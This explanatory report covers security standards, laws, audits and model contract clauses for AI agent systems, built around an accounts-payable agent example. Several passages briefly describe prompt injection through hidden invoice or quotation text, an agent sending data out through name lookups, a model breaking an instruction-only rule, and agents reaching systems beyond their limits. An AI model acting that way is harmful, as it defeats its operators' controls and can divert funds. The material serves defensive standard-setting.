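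The ITU's members are governments, and companies join alongside them. Government membership gives ITU standards weight with states but exposes the work to disputes between those states. China's TC260 is even closer to the state. Chinese companies and research institutes help draft its standards, but the government sets the direction, so the main risk is that the standards serve the state's aims at users' expense.

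People take part in the IETF as individuals, and there are no formal votes. A working group's chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Anyone can join a mailing list and read the arguments. Large companies still have an advantage because they can pay engineers to take part, but they have to make their case in public.

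Industry groups are usually faster because fewer parties have to agree. MCP's maintainers issued four versions of the protocol in roughly its first year, and the authorisation rules changed substantially between them. Quick revision lets the maintainers fix mistakes, but buyers have to check which version a product supports. The companies that write these specifications also sell the products, so they have little reason to include a requirement that most of their own products would fail.

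The boundary between industry texts and formal standards may become less strict in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of outside specifications under certain conditions. A specification like MCP's might then become part of the formal system, and the Commission would have to decide how open a group must be before the EU relies on its work.

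### Scope and testability

The table groups the texts by what they mainly cover. The texts whose requirements an assessor could test most reliably tend to cover the least of the agent system.

| Main scope | Text | Position in December 2026 | How testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | High for management processes, with no direct test of an agent's security |
| Organisation | CIS companion guides | Guidance | Moderate, since assessors can check inventories and settings |
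| Model | TC260's requirements for generative AI | Published | High for the content of answers, with numerical pass marks |
| Model and its data | prEN 18282 | Draft, with its status after July uncertain | Potentially moderate, depending on the final acceptance criteria |
| System | EN 304 223 | Published | Mixed, from exact file checks to attack resistance without a pass mark |
| System | ISO/IEC 27090 | Published | Low, since it is guidance |
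| System | Singapore's addendum | Issued for consultation, with its final status uncertain | Low, since it offers measures to consider |
| System | Coalition for Secure AI's principles | Published | Low, apart from a few design choices that assessors can inspect |
| System | OWASP's agentic top ten | Published | Low, since it lists risks without required results |
| System | ITU work on multi-agent security | Proposed in 2025, with later progress uncertain | None yet |
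| Protocol | MCP's authorisation rules | Published and often revised | High, but only for products that use them |
| Protocol | IETF proposals on agent identity | Mostly individual drafts | Potentially high once the wording is stable |

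## Who could make the standards binding?

By December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had a law requiring anyone to follow a standard written specifically for agent systems. Legislators, regulators, buyers and courts can each give a voluntary standard legal force, but they have power over different companies. The newest American state laws bind the few developers that train the largest models. The security of the accounts-payable agent depends more on the vendor that builds it and the company that runs it. Those two are more likely to be bound by European product law, financial regulators and private contracts.

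### European product law

EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The link between the two is the presumption of conformity, which works as follows:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers a legal requirement.
2. The standards bodies draft and adopt it.
3. The Commission assesses the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
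4. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the matching requirement, unless they have evidence that it does not.

A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove by other means that its product complies. ETSI's EN 304 223 is already a European Standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the Commission cites it for that law. If the standards arrive late or prove inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that have the same effect as a cited standard.

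The AI Act's main security requirement is in Article 15, which says high-risk AI systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article applies to the system, so it can cover an agent's tools and software as well as its model. But it covers only high-risk uses, which would include an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that pays suppliers.

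The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties have also been postponed, under an amending law of July 2026 known as the Omnibus. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

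The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, evaluate them, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must adequately protect those models and their physical infrastructure. This requirement mainly guards against theft or tampering and covers little of what a customer builds around a model.

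Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The Cyber Resilience Act could apply more directly to the accounts-payable agent. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whatever their purpose, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products must resist unauthorised access, limit the damage from incidents and record security-relevant activity. Those requirements would apply to the payment tool and its credential, and meeting harmonised standards can again give a presumption of conformity.

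Whether an agent counts as a product depends on how the vendor supplies it:

- Agent software that the finance company buys and installs on its own server is a product.
- A service that staff use only through a web browser generally is not. Cloud processing does count if an installed product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for its design.
- An agent that the company builds solely for its own use never reaches the market, so the Act does not apply.

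Many agents fall between these cases. A vendor might install a small connector on the customer's server and send every invoice to a model that another company runs. The connector is a product, but the vendor did not design the model.

The Act also requires manufacturers to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Attackers hijacked all 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, so hardly any vendor of agents could comply if susceptibility to prompt injection is itself such a vulnerability. It would be more workable to count it as one only if an injection can still cause harm once the outer controls are in place. A harmonised standard could settle which interpretation applies.

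### State laws in the United States

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states that regulate developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how the developer incorporates national and international standards and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces.

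A developer could satisfy the first of these duties by explaining that it follows very few standards. But the state attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer's framework says that it routes its agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, as the federal key practices of October recommend, Illinois can enforce that commitment even though the federal advice is voluntary.

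The law has a second way to make guidance binding. Under the state senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are equivalent to the Illinois rules. A developer may follow a designated document instead of those rules, but then violates the act if it fails to meet the document's standards. To be designated, a document must require independent audits, so the October key practices probably do not qualify.

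Illinois also requires annual audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires them. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The senate's text does not require the auditor to try to hijack an agent.

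The law's definition of catastrophic risk further limits its reach. A risk qualifies only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Theft by a model without meaningful human oversight can count, but a diverted supplier payment is far too small. The Senate's text also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. That exclusion could cover a loss that results mainly from careless permissions, which system-level security is meant to prevent.

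Even the July attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable. Nobody died, and no one has reported damage near $1 billion. The only other ground for reporting is that a model deceived its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois both expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. A supplier or a hacked company therefore has to rely on the attorney general or sue under another law.

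California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish frameworks. In September 2026, the state added two laws about the people who check AI systems. MLex (2026) reports that one of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a 2025 draft would have required audit reports to explain how the client could meet widely recognised industry standards.

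SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify them, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law covers AI systems as well as models, so a NIST overlay for agents could end up on the state's list.

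SB 813 does not require any developer or user of AI to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a listed standard does not by itself create liability. It mentions cyber security only in connection with lapses by the auditors and information that they may redact. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit to a listed standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court may weigh it but can still find the defendant liable.

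Earlier drafts would have given certification much more legal weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft that granted civil immunity for harm from certified AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises another, which created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, leaving an injured person to disprove it. Either draft would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but a weak standard would have shielded careless developers. The enacted law reduces both that incentive and the damage a weak standard could do.

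### Federal levers

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by December 2026, though two members of the House had drafted one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that their June proposal would require large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that the draft would give the NIST centre a statutory basis and have it develop AI security standards, but those would remain voluntary.

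For three years, the draft would also have pre-empted (overridden) state laws on how developers build AI. The draft was later split into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties, so the bill would require little of the finance company that runs a payment agent.

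The November elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that the bill's Democratic author was reworking it to override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If the new version passed, federal law would set a minimum, and Illinois could keep any stricter rules.

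The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe its four layers:

- internal controls, including measures to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
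- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and oversees repairs

The first layer addresses the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord sets no penalty and no common test method, so each company's evaluator can apply a different measure. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These could become useful to the industry, though six companies would be writing rules that they themselves would have to follow. A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, and could recommend firmer rules.

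Existing federal powers, starting with procurement, may do more for agent systems. NIST's SP 800-53 is optional for private companies, but federal agencies have to apply its controls to their own information systems. If NIST completes its overlays for agents, the government could require agencies and their suppliers to use them without waiting for Congress. In November 2025, for example, the Defense Department began phasing cybersecurity certification into its contracts, based largely on another NIST publication. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can lose the contract and face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

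The second is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. After hackers repeatedly broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems, the FTC sued the company over its poor security. Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice of what the law required, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The court noted that a nonbinding FTC guide for businesses had already recommended several of the missing precautions. The FTC could use NIST's identity tenets in a similar way against a vendor whose customers' agents all share one password. It could also act against a vendor that falsely advertised compliance with a standard. A first offence under this general power usually leads to an order to improve, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

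### A financial regulator

Sector regulators can bind the organisation that uses an agent, whereas the frontier laws mostly do not. New York's Department of Financial Services licenses insurers, many banks and other financial firms, and its cyber security regulation applies to all of them. It would therefore cover a New York insurer that used the accounts-payable agent.

The insurer must limit users' access to systems holding confidential information to what their jobs require, and must review that access at least once a year. It must also assess the security of its outside suppliers, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and each year either certify that it complied or disclose where it fell short. Giving an agent the finance manager's full access would be hard to defend under these rules, regardless of who trained the model. The department enforces the rules, and in January 2025 PayPal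 agreed to pay it $2 million over failures that had exposed customers' data.

The regulation shows how advice can become law. NIST and others had long recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a person to prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code from a phone. Since November 2025, the department has required it for nearly everyone who accesses a firm's systems. Least privilege has also gone from a recommendation to a requirement.

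But the department wrote the rules with people in mind. An agent does not carry a phone, and its job is whatever the insurer has configured it to do. In October 2024, the department published guidance on AI that added no new requirements and explained how the existing ones apply to AI risks. It could endorse an overlay or an identity standard for agents in the same way. That would be much quicker than new legislation, but it would cover only the firms the department licenses.

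### Courts, contracts and insurers

A court can also give a voluntary standard legal weight after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. A published standard is evidence of what reasonable care involves, which is why a lawyer in the National Law Review expects the October key practices to become a benchmark. The standard does not decide the case, though, and a court can find that a whole industry falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios that would have warned them, even though most tugs had none.

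Another judgment, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details costs the company $4,000 a year, and without the calls it has a 5% chance each year of losing $150,000. The expected loss is $7,500, so skipping the calls would be negligent. Real cases seldom have such exact figures, and a standard helps by recording which precautions specialists consider worth their cost.

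American courts have had to decide who bears the loss when a fraudster diverts a payment. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and sent a buyer false payment instructions. The buyer lost more than $700,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial to decide which side had been in a better position to prevent the fraud. If an AI agent had made the payment, lawyers would have asked whether its payment tool checked the account, and a standard requiring that check would have been useful evidence.

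Some legislatures reward voluntary compliance. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 27001, a defence against certain claims over data breaches. A similar law for AI agents would give small companies a reason to adopt a standard without forcing them to, but its benefit to security would depend on the quality of the frameworks it recognised.

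The finance company might not be able to sue its vendor for negligence, because many US states restrict such claims between contracting parties when the losses are purely financial. Its claim would then depend mainly on their contract, which could require the vendor to meet EN 304 223 or to block any payment to an unapproved account. Large buyers can insist on such terms, but a small company usually has to accept the vendor's terms, which may limit compensation to the fees it has paid. Hugging Face had no contract covering OpenAI's tests, so it could not rely on contract terms at all.

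Insurers set conditions too. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The customer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could similarly ask whether an agent's credentials expire and whether the agent can edit its own logs. So far, insurers have little data on losses from agents to base prices on. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. If insurers exclude agents altogether, their customers get no discount for following a standard.

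| Route | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Consequence of a breach | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Supplying a system for a high-risk use, from December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The agent system, if its use is high-risk |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Supplying a model in the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Mainly the model |
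| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Selling a connected product in the EU, mostly from December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Agent software sold as a product |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Developing a frontier model, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The developer |
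| California's SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation | Applying to the state | Loss of designation | Models and systems, through optional audits |
| Federal procurement | Agencies and contractors | A contract | Lost work, and triple damages for false claims | Any system the contract covers |
| FTC | Most businesses | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order, then fines for breaking it | The whole agent system |
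| White House accord | Six signatories | Signing | None in the accord | The developer's models and controls |
| New York financial regulation | Licensed financial firms | Holding a licence | Fines and orders | The user's systems and suppliers |
| Negligence and contract | Anyone who owed care or made a promise | Harm, or a broken term | Compensation | The whole agent system |
| Insurance | Policyholders | Buying cover | Loss of cover | Whatever the insurer asks about |

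### Mandates or voluntary adoption

The main argument for a mandate is that those who decide how secure an agent will be do not bear all the losses. Hugging Face could not have negotiated tighter network limits for OpenAI's agents, and a supplier cannot inspect its customer's payment agent. Victims can seek compensation in court, but only if they can identify who was responsible and afford to sue. Developers also face competitive pressure, because one that pauses to repair its sandboxes may fall behind those that do not. The accord relies on all six signatories resisting that pressure, although nobody can penalise them for giving in to it.

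However, a legislature cannot sensibly mandate a standard that is not ready. The EU set dates for its high-risk duties before the standards were finished, and had to postpone the duties when the standards ran late. Many existing clauses, such as the one in EN 304 223 on withstanding attacks, are too vague to enforce fairly. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly, and a law that cited the first version of MCP would soon have required outdated security. Compliance costs would burden small vendors most, which might leave the market to companies that can afford large legal departments.

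These objections are strong against requiring a minimum score for a model's resistance to attack, where results still depend on the attacker. They are much weaker against controls that an assessor can check the same way every time, such as a payment service rejecting a token meant for another server. They also become weaker as the possible harm to outsiders grows. The best candidates for an early mandate are therefore a few checkable controls on agents that can move money or reach other organisations' systems. For the rest, Illinois's approach is a reasonable start. It requires developers to publish their methods, submit to audits and keep their own promises, but it is weakened by letting each developer decide what to promise.

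## How would a requirement for an agent system be written?

Suppose two assessors check whether the accounts-payable agent follows the instruction "apply least privilege". One accepts the agent's permission to make payments because its job is to pay suppliers. The other fails the company because the permission lets the agent pay any bank account. Neither has misread the instruction, because it doesn't specify how narrow a permission must be.

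### The parts of a requirement

Under a proposal in the ITU workshop report, a requirement for an agent would combine a model of the system in which the agent acts, a definition of safe behaviour within that model, and evidence from the agent that its actions comply. Civil engineers similarly use physics models, load limits and design files. The proposal responds to a "crisis of review", in which the person responsible for an agent's work either becomes a bottleneck or approves everything without reading it. Writing the constraints in advance moves the review to before the agent acts.

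In a written clause, these elements become six parts.

| Part | In the accounts-payable agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The agent's software, payment tool, supplier register and credentials | The vendor submits only the model for assessment |
| Responsible party | The company that runs the agent | Vendor and customer each assume the other checks the accounts |
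| Condition | Every time the agent requests a payment | The company checks only new suppliers |
| Measurable property | The system refuses any account missing from the register | Assessors disagree about what is "adequate" |
| Verification method | The assessor requests a payment to an unlisted account | One assessor reads the settings and another attempts an attack |
| Evidence kept | A record of each request and decision | Nobody can tell whether the control worked last month |

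### From a principle to a clause

NIST is already adapting the least-privilege control in SP 800-53 for AI. Its January outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) applies the control to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests that organisations consider giving pipelines and services separate identities. NIST put this advice in the control's explanatory discussion and left the requirement itself unchanged. An assessor could check whether the accounts-payable agent has its own account, but the company still decides which "assigned functions" determine the agent's minimum access. Of the 11 sample controls in the outline, only the one on vulnerability scanning suggests a value for a blank that organisations fill in.

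A stricter draft could list the functions: "The agent shall have permission only to read the accounts mailbox, search purchase orders and request payments." Both assessors would compare the same list with the system's settings, but the list would still allow payments to any account.

The next draft limits whom the agent can pay and how much: "The agent shall pay only approved accounts, and no more than the value of the purchase order." It doesn't specify how these limits are enforced. The company could claim to comply by putting the rule in the model's instructions, but Opus 5 broke a rule that existed only as an instruction. The clause therefore also has to specify where the payment check runs and how to test it.

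The two clauses below are invented examples and do not come from any published standard. The "deployer" is the organisation that runs the agent.

A requirement on payment authority could read as follows: This clause applies to any agent system that can cause money to leave the deployer's accounts. The deployer shall keep a register of approved supplier accounts and set a limit on payments without human approval. The agent's credentials shall not permit changes to either. The "payment gate", the last software under the deployer's control that a payment passes through, shall refuse a payment unless (a) the receiving account is on the register; (b) the payment cites an open purchase order issued to that supplier; (c) all payments against the order, including this one, total no more than its value; and (d) that total is within the limit, or a person named by the deployer has approved the payment.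 The gate shall run outside any environment that the agent can modify, and shall refuse a payment if it cannot complete a check. The assessor shall test the gate by sending it requests directly with the agent's credential, without using the model. The gate shall accept a valid request and refuse any request that breaches any one of conditions (a) to (d) or is made while the register is offline. If two simultaneous requests together exceed the limit, it shall refuse at least one. For every request, the deployer shall keep for two years the agent's identity, the account and amount, the versions of the rules and register in force, the decision, the name of any approver and the bank's reference.

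> **Illustrative clause B: network access.** (B1) This clause applies to every environment in which the agent can run code or open a network connection. (B2) The deployer shall keep a list of permitted destinations, with the purpose of each and the name of the person who approved it. (B3) A control outside the environment shall block all other outbound traffic, including name lookups. (B4) From inside the environment, the assessor shall try to reach an unlisted site by its name and by its numeric address, and to send data out in a name lookup. Each attempt shall fail and appear in the log within five minutes. (B5) The deployer shall keep the list, its earlier versions and the log for one year.

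The tests in A5 bypass the model, so the results do not depend on how it responds to prompts. They include simultaneous requests because a gate that checks the total before recording either payment would let both through, even if together they exceeded the limit. Clause B covers name lookups, which turn a site's name into a numeric address, because an agent can hide small amounts of data in them. Unlike the federal key practices, clause B has no "where possible" exception. If the agent needs another destination, someone has to approve it by name.

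The time limits here are placeholders, and a standards committee would have to justify any it adopted. The clauses also would not prevent some kinds of fraud. An employee might be tricked into adding a fraudster's account to the register, or an approved supplier might bill for goods it never delivered.

### Where the check has to run

Koch and Wellbrock (2026) object in *Beyond Task Success* that governance texts state obligations without identifying where software can enforce them or what record would prove compliance. In their example, a procurement agent relies on an outdated supplier record and sends an order to an unapproved supplier. The company had a rule about approved suppliers, but no check applied it when the order went out.

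They propose four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs:

- Observability (O): Can the system observe the event before or as it happens?
- Decidability (D): Is the rule clear enough to automate?
- Timeliness (T): Can the system intervene early enough without defeating the task?
- Attestability (A): Can someone reconstruct from records what happened?

A requirement is a candidate for an automatic check while the agent runs if the first three answers are all yes. If any of them is no but the records are good enough, the requirement belongs mainly in a later audit. People have to judge rules that depend on contested values, such as whether an agent ranks suppliers fairly. If the system can neither observe the event nor reconstruct it, the designers have to deal with the risk before deployment.

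The rule on approved accounts easily passes the first three questions. A rule to pay only for goods received also passes if the warehouse records deliveries. A consultant's advice leaves no delivery record, so a manager would have to approve that payment or an auditor review it afterwards.

Automatic checks can also be too strict. Koch and Wellbrock describe a policy that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. Clause A would likewise block payment to an emergency plumber who had no purchase order, so the company would need a procedure for staff to make that payment themselves.

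The objection applies more to management standards than to protocols. MCP's authorisation rules, for example, already specify which server must check a token. The four questions are also untested as a drafting method. Koch and Wellbrock derived them from 24 sources without new experiments and relied mainly on public summaries of the ISO standards. They left it to later research to test whether different people would reach the same answers.

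### Naming a mechanism or a result

Clause A requires a result at a particular point and lets engineers choose the mechanism. It doesn't name a design such as CaMeL, because that would exclude better ones, and the result it requires is narrow enough to test. This approach works because ordinary code makes the final decision at the payment gate.

Some threats have no equivalent point of control. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for frontier AI developers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content in data from outside. The draft therefore requires developers to hold the data in an isolated area until automated screening and human review are complete, and to invest in detection research, but it does not require detection to succeed. An assessor can check that developers took these steps, but not that the data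 is safe.

### Tiers for attackers and for authority

A finance company does not need the same defences as a developer guarding a frontier model against foreign intelligence agencies. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft (RAND, 2024). Each level describes the attackers a system can probably withstand, and adds to the measures in the levels below. The table's example for the fifth level (SL5) comes from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

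| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Storing weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
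| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and scored each one's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. It generally assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack the measure prevents. Readers can therefore trace a measure back to a threat, although the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones.

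RAND chose fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements can define strong security very differently. These differences matter most when a failure would harm people outside the organisation. But RAND warns that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its own needs, and says its measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning the top level into a standard. They define the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, which is more specific than "a sophisticated adversary". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the method to a different asset, research knowledge, which a person can sometimes leak in a brief conversation.

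Attacker-based levels, which industrial control standards also use, work less well as the only scale for agents. RAND's levels cover theft of model weights, which the finance company probably does not hold, and exclude prompt injection unless it leads to code execution. A fraudster with modest skills might need only one convincing invoice, and the split payment involved no attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

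A standard for agents therefore also needs tiers for what an agent can do without human approval. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Agent's authority | Example | Illustrative minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and drafts | Prepares payments for a clerk to release | Its own identity and a log |
| Acts within fixed limits | Pays approved accounts up to $10,000 | Clauses A and B |
| Changes its own limits | Adds suppliers to the register and pays them | Approval of every change by two people |

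The agent's authority would determine which clauses apply, and the expected attacker would determine how hard the assessor tests them. The agent in the last row could not comply with A2 as written, so the company would have to give the job of adding suppliers to someone else or persuade the standards committee that two approvals are an adequate substitute.

### Dividing the duties

At least four parties may contribute to one agent system: the model developer, the integrator that builds an agent around the model, the tool providers and the deployer. EN 304 223 has no separate role for a tool provider. A workable rule is to give each duty to the party that can change the relevant component and require that party to pass on the information the others need.

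| Party | Duty in the accounts-payable system | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test resistance to prompt injection | Results, test conditions and notice of model changes |
| Integrator | Route every payment through the gate and keep credentials away from the model | A list of tools, permissions and routes to the bank |
| Tool provider | Enforce the limits in each token | An accurate description of the tool and notice of changes |
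| Deployer | Maintain the register, payment limit and list of approvers | Records for the assessor |

The bank's payment service may not be able to total the payments made against one purchase order. Clause A therefore defines the gate as the last software that the deployer controls. If the bank cannot do the check, the company has to place its own program in front of the bank's service.

The company remains responsible for clause A even if it buys the gate from a vendor. A small company cannot inspect the vendor's code, so its contract should require the vendor to supply test results. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach to hardware, where suppliers must pass security requirements on to their subcontractors.

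### Finding gaps with a matrix

Individual clauses can be sound and still leave part of the system unprotected. Gekker and colleagues propose checking for gaps with a matrix of security objectives and system components. They suggest four objectives to start with:

- redundancy
- supervision
- isolation
- identity, permissions and attestation (proof of exactly which software is running)

Their example components are hardware, containers, networking, models and data. A container is a package in which software runs separately from other programs. They suggest that container isolation should apply everywhere, but that spare hardware may be impractical outside critical infrastructure.

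The illustrative matrix below omits hardware, on the assumption that the company rents it from a cloud provider. It adds the payment tool because the original list doesn't include tools.

| Component | Redundancy | Supervision | Isolation | Identity, permissions and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A clean copy ready to start | Alerts about unexpected programs | No access to other departments' files | Its own account and a check of the software version |
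| Network | A second connection only if delays are costly | A log of blocked connections | Clause B | Connections only from the agent's machine |
| Model | A tested substitute for outages | Alerts about unusual tool requests | No access to credentials | A recorded model version |
| Data | A backup of the supplier register | Alerts when a supplier's account changes | Emails stored apart from the register | Permission to read the register but not edit it |
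| Payment tool | Manual payment by staff | Daily comparison with bank records | Clause A4 | Clauses A2 and A3 |

Each entry is only a starting point for a clause. "Alerts when a supplier's account changes", for example, does not specify who receives the alert or how soon. Some entries may not need a clause, since a company that can wait a day to pay its suppliers has little use for a second network connection.

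### Joining compliant components

Even a full matrix can leave out dangers that arise when components work together. Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent that can order up to $10,000 of goods from approved suppliers. This agent complies with its own clauses, and the accounts-payable agent complies with clause A.

Until then, an employee had issued every purchase order. Now hidden text in a supplier's quotation can lead the purchasing agent to order unwanted goods. The accounts-payable agent then pays for them, because the order is open, the account is approved and the amount is within the limit. Clause A relied on someone independent issuing the order, but did not require it.

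Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI chips, where an attacker can extract data by combining operations that are each authorised. They identify two promising approaches. The chip could verify the sequence of operations, or developers could permit only operations verified as safe both alone and in combination. For agents, the first resembles the policies in Sapien that depend on earlier steps, and the second resembles a fixed workflow.

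A standard could require each assessed component to come with a list of its assumptions. For clause A, one assumption would be "A person who is not relying on an agent's recommendation issued the purchase order." Anyone who joined two components would have to show what guarantees each assumption in the new system, and add a control for any assumption that nothing guarantees. Here, the company could require an employee to approve the purchasing agent's orders. The method still depends on somebody noticing the assumption and writing it down.

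### Deciding which changes matter

An agent system can change many times between assessments. NIST's outline suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals based on risk. But it warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. A company therefore cannot tell from the size of a change whether it is significant.

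*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes recording each prompt, model, tool, skill and policy as an item with its own version. A baseline records the approved versions, and links show which items depend on others. When an item changes, software marks it with a level of impact, passes that impact to the items that depend on it, and repeats until no mark changes. Marks can only rise and the number of levels is limited, so the process always ends, with the same result whatever order the software processes the items in.

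Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, tested the method on configurations from three agent frameworks. The method's results depend on complete records of the links between items, and it could miss a vendor's unannounced change to a hosted model.

For the accounts-payable agent, a standard could set these triggers:

| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | The whole agent's resistance to attack, but not A5, which bypasses the model |
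| The company rewrites the prompt | A fixed set of ordinary and hostile invoices |
| The integrator adds a tool | Permissions, network access and assumptions about other components |
| The manager raises the payment limit | The authority tier and approval rules, before the new limit takes effect |
| The integrator changes the gate | Every test in A5, before release |
| A clerk adds a supplier | Nothing, provided the register records who approved it |

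The agent's memory can change with every invoice, and the system can't be reassessed each time, so the protections in clauses A and B have to hold whatever the memory contains.

### Keeping detailed clauses current

Detailed clauses can become obsolete quickly, as MCP's frequent revisions show. NIST's overlays have moved much more slowly. In January 2026, NIST planned to release the first overlay drafts by the end of June, leave the volume on agents until last, and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October but still has only the January outline for download. Gekker and colleagues recommend regular revision and rules for handling threats that the current text does not cover.

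A standard can be both precise and quick to revise if its body states lasting outcomes and its technical details go in annexes that can change separately.

| Body of the standard | Replaceable annex |
|---|---|
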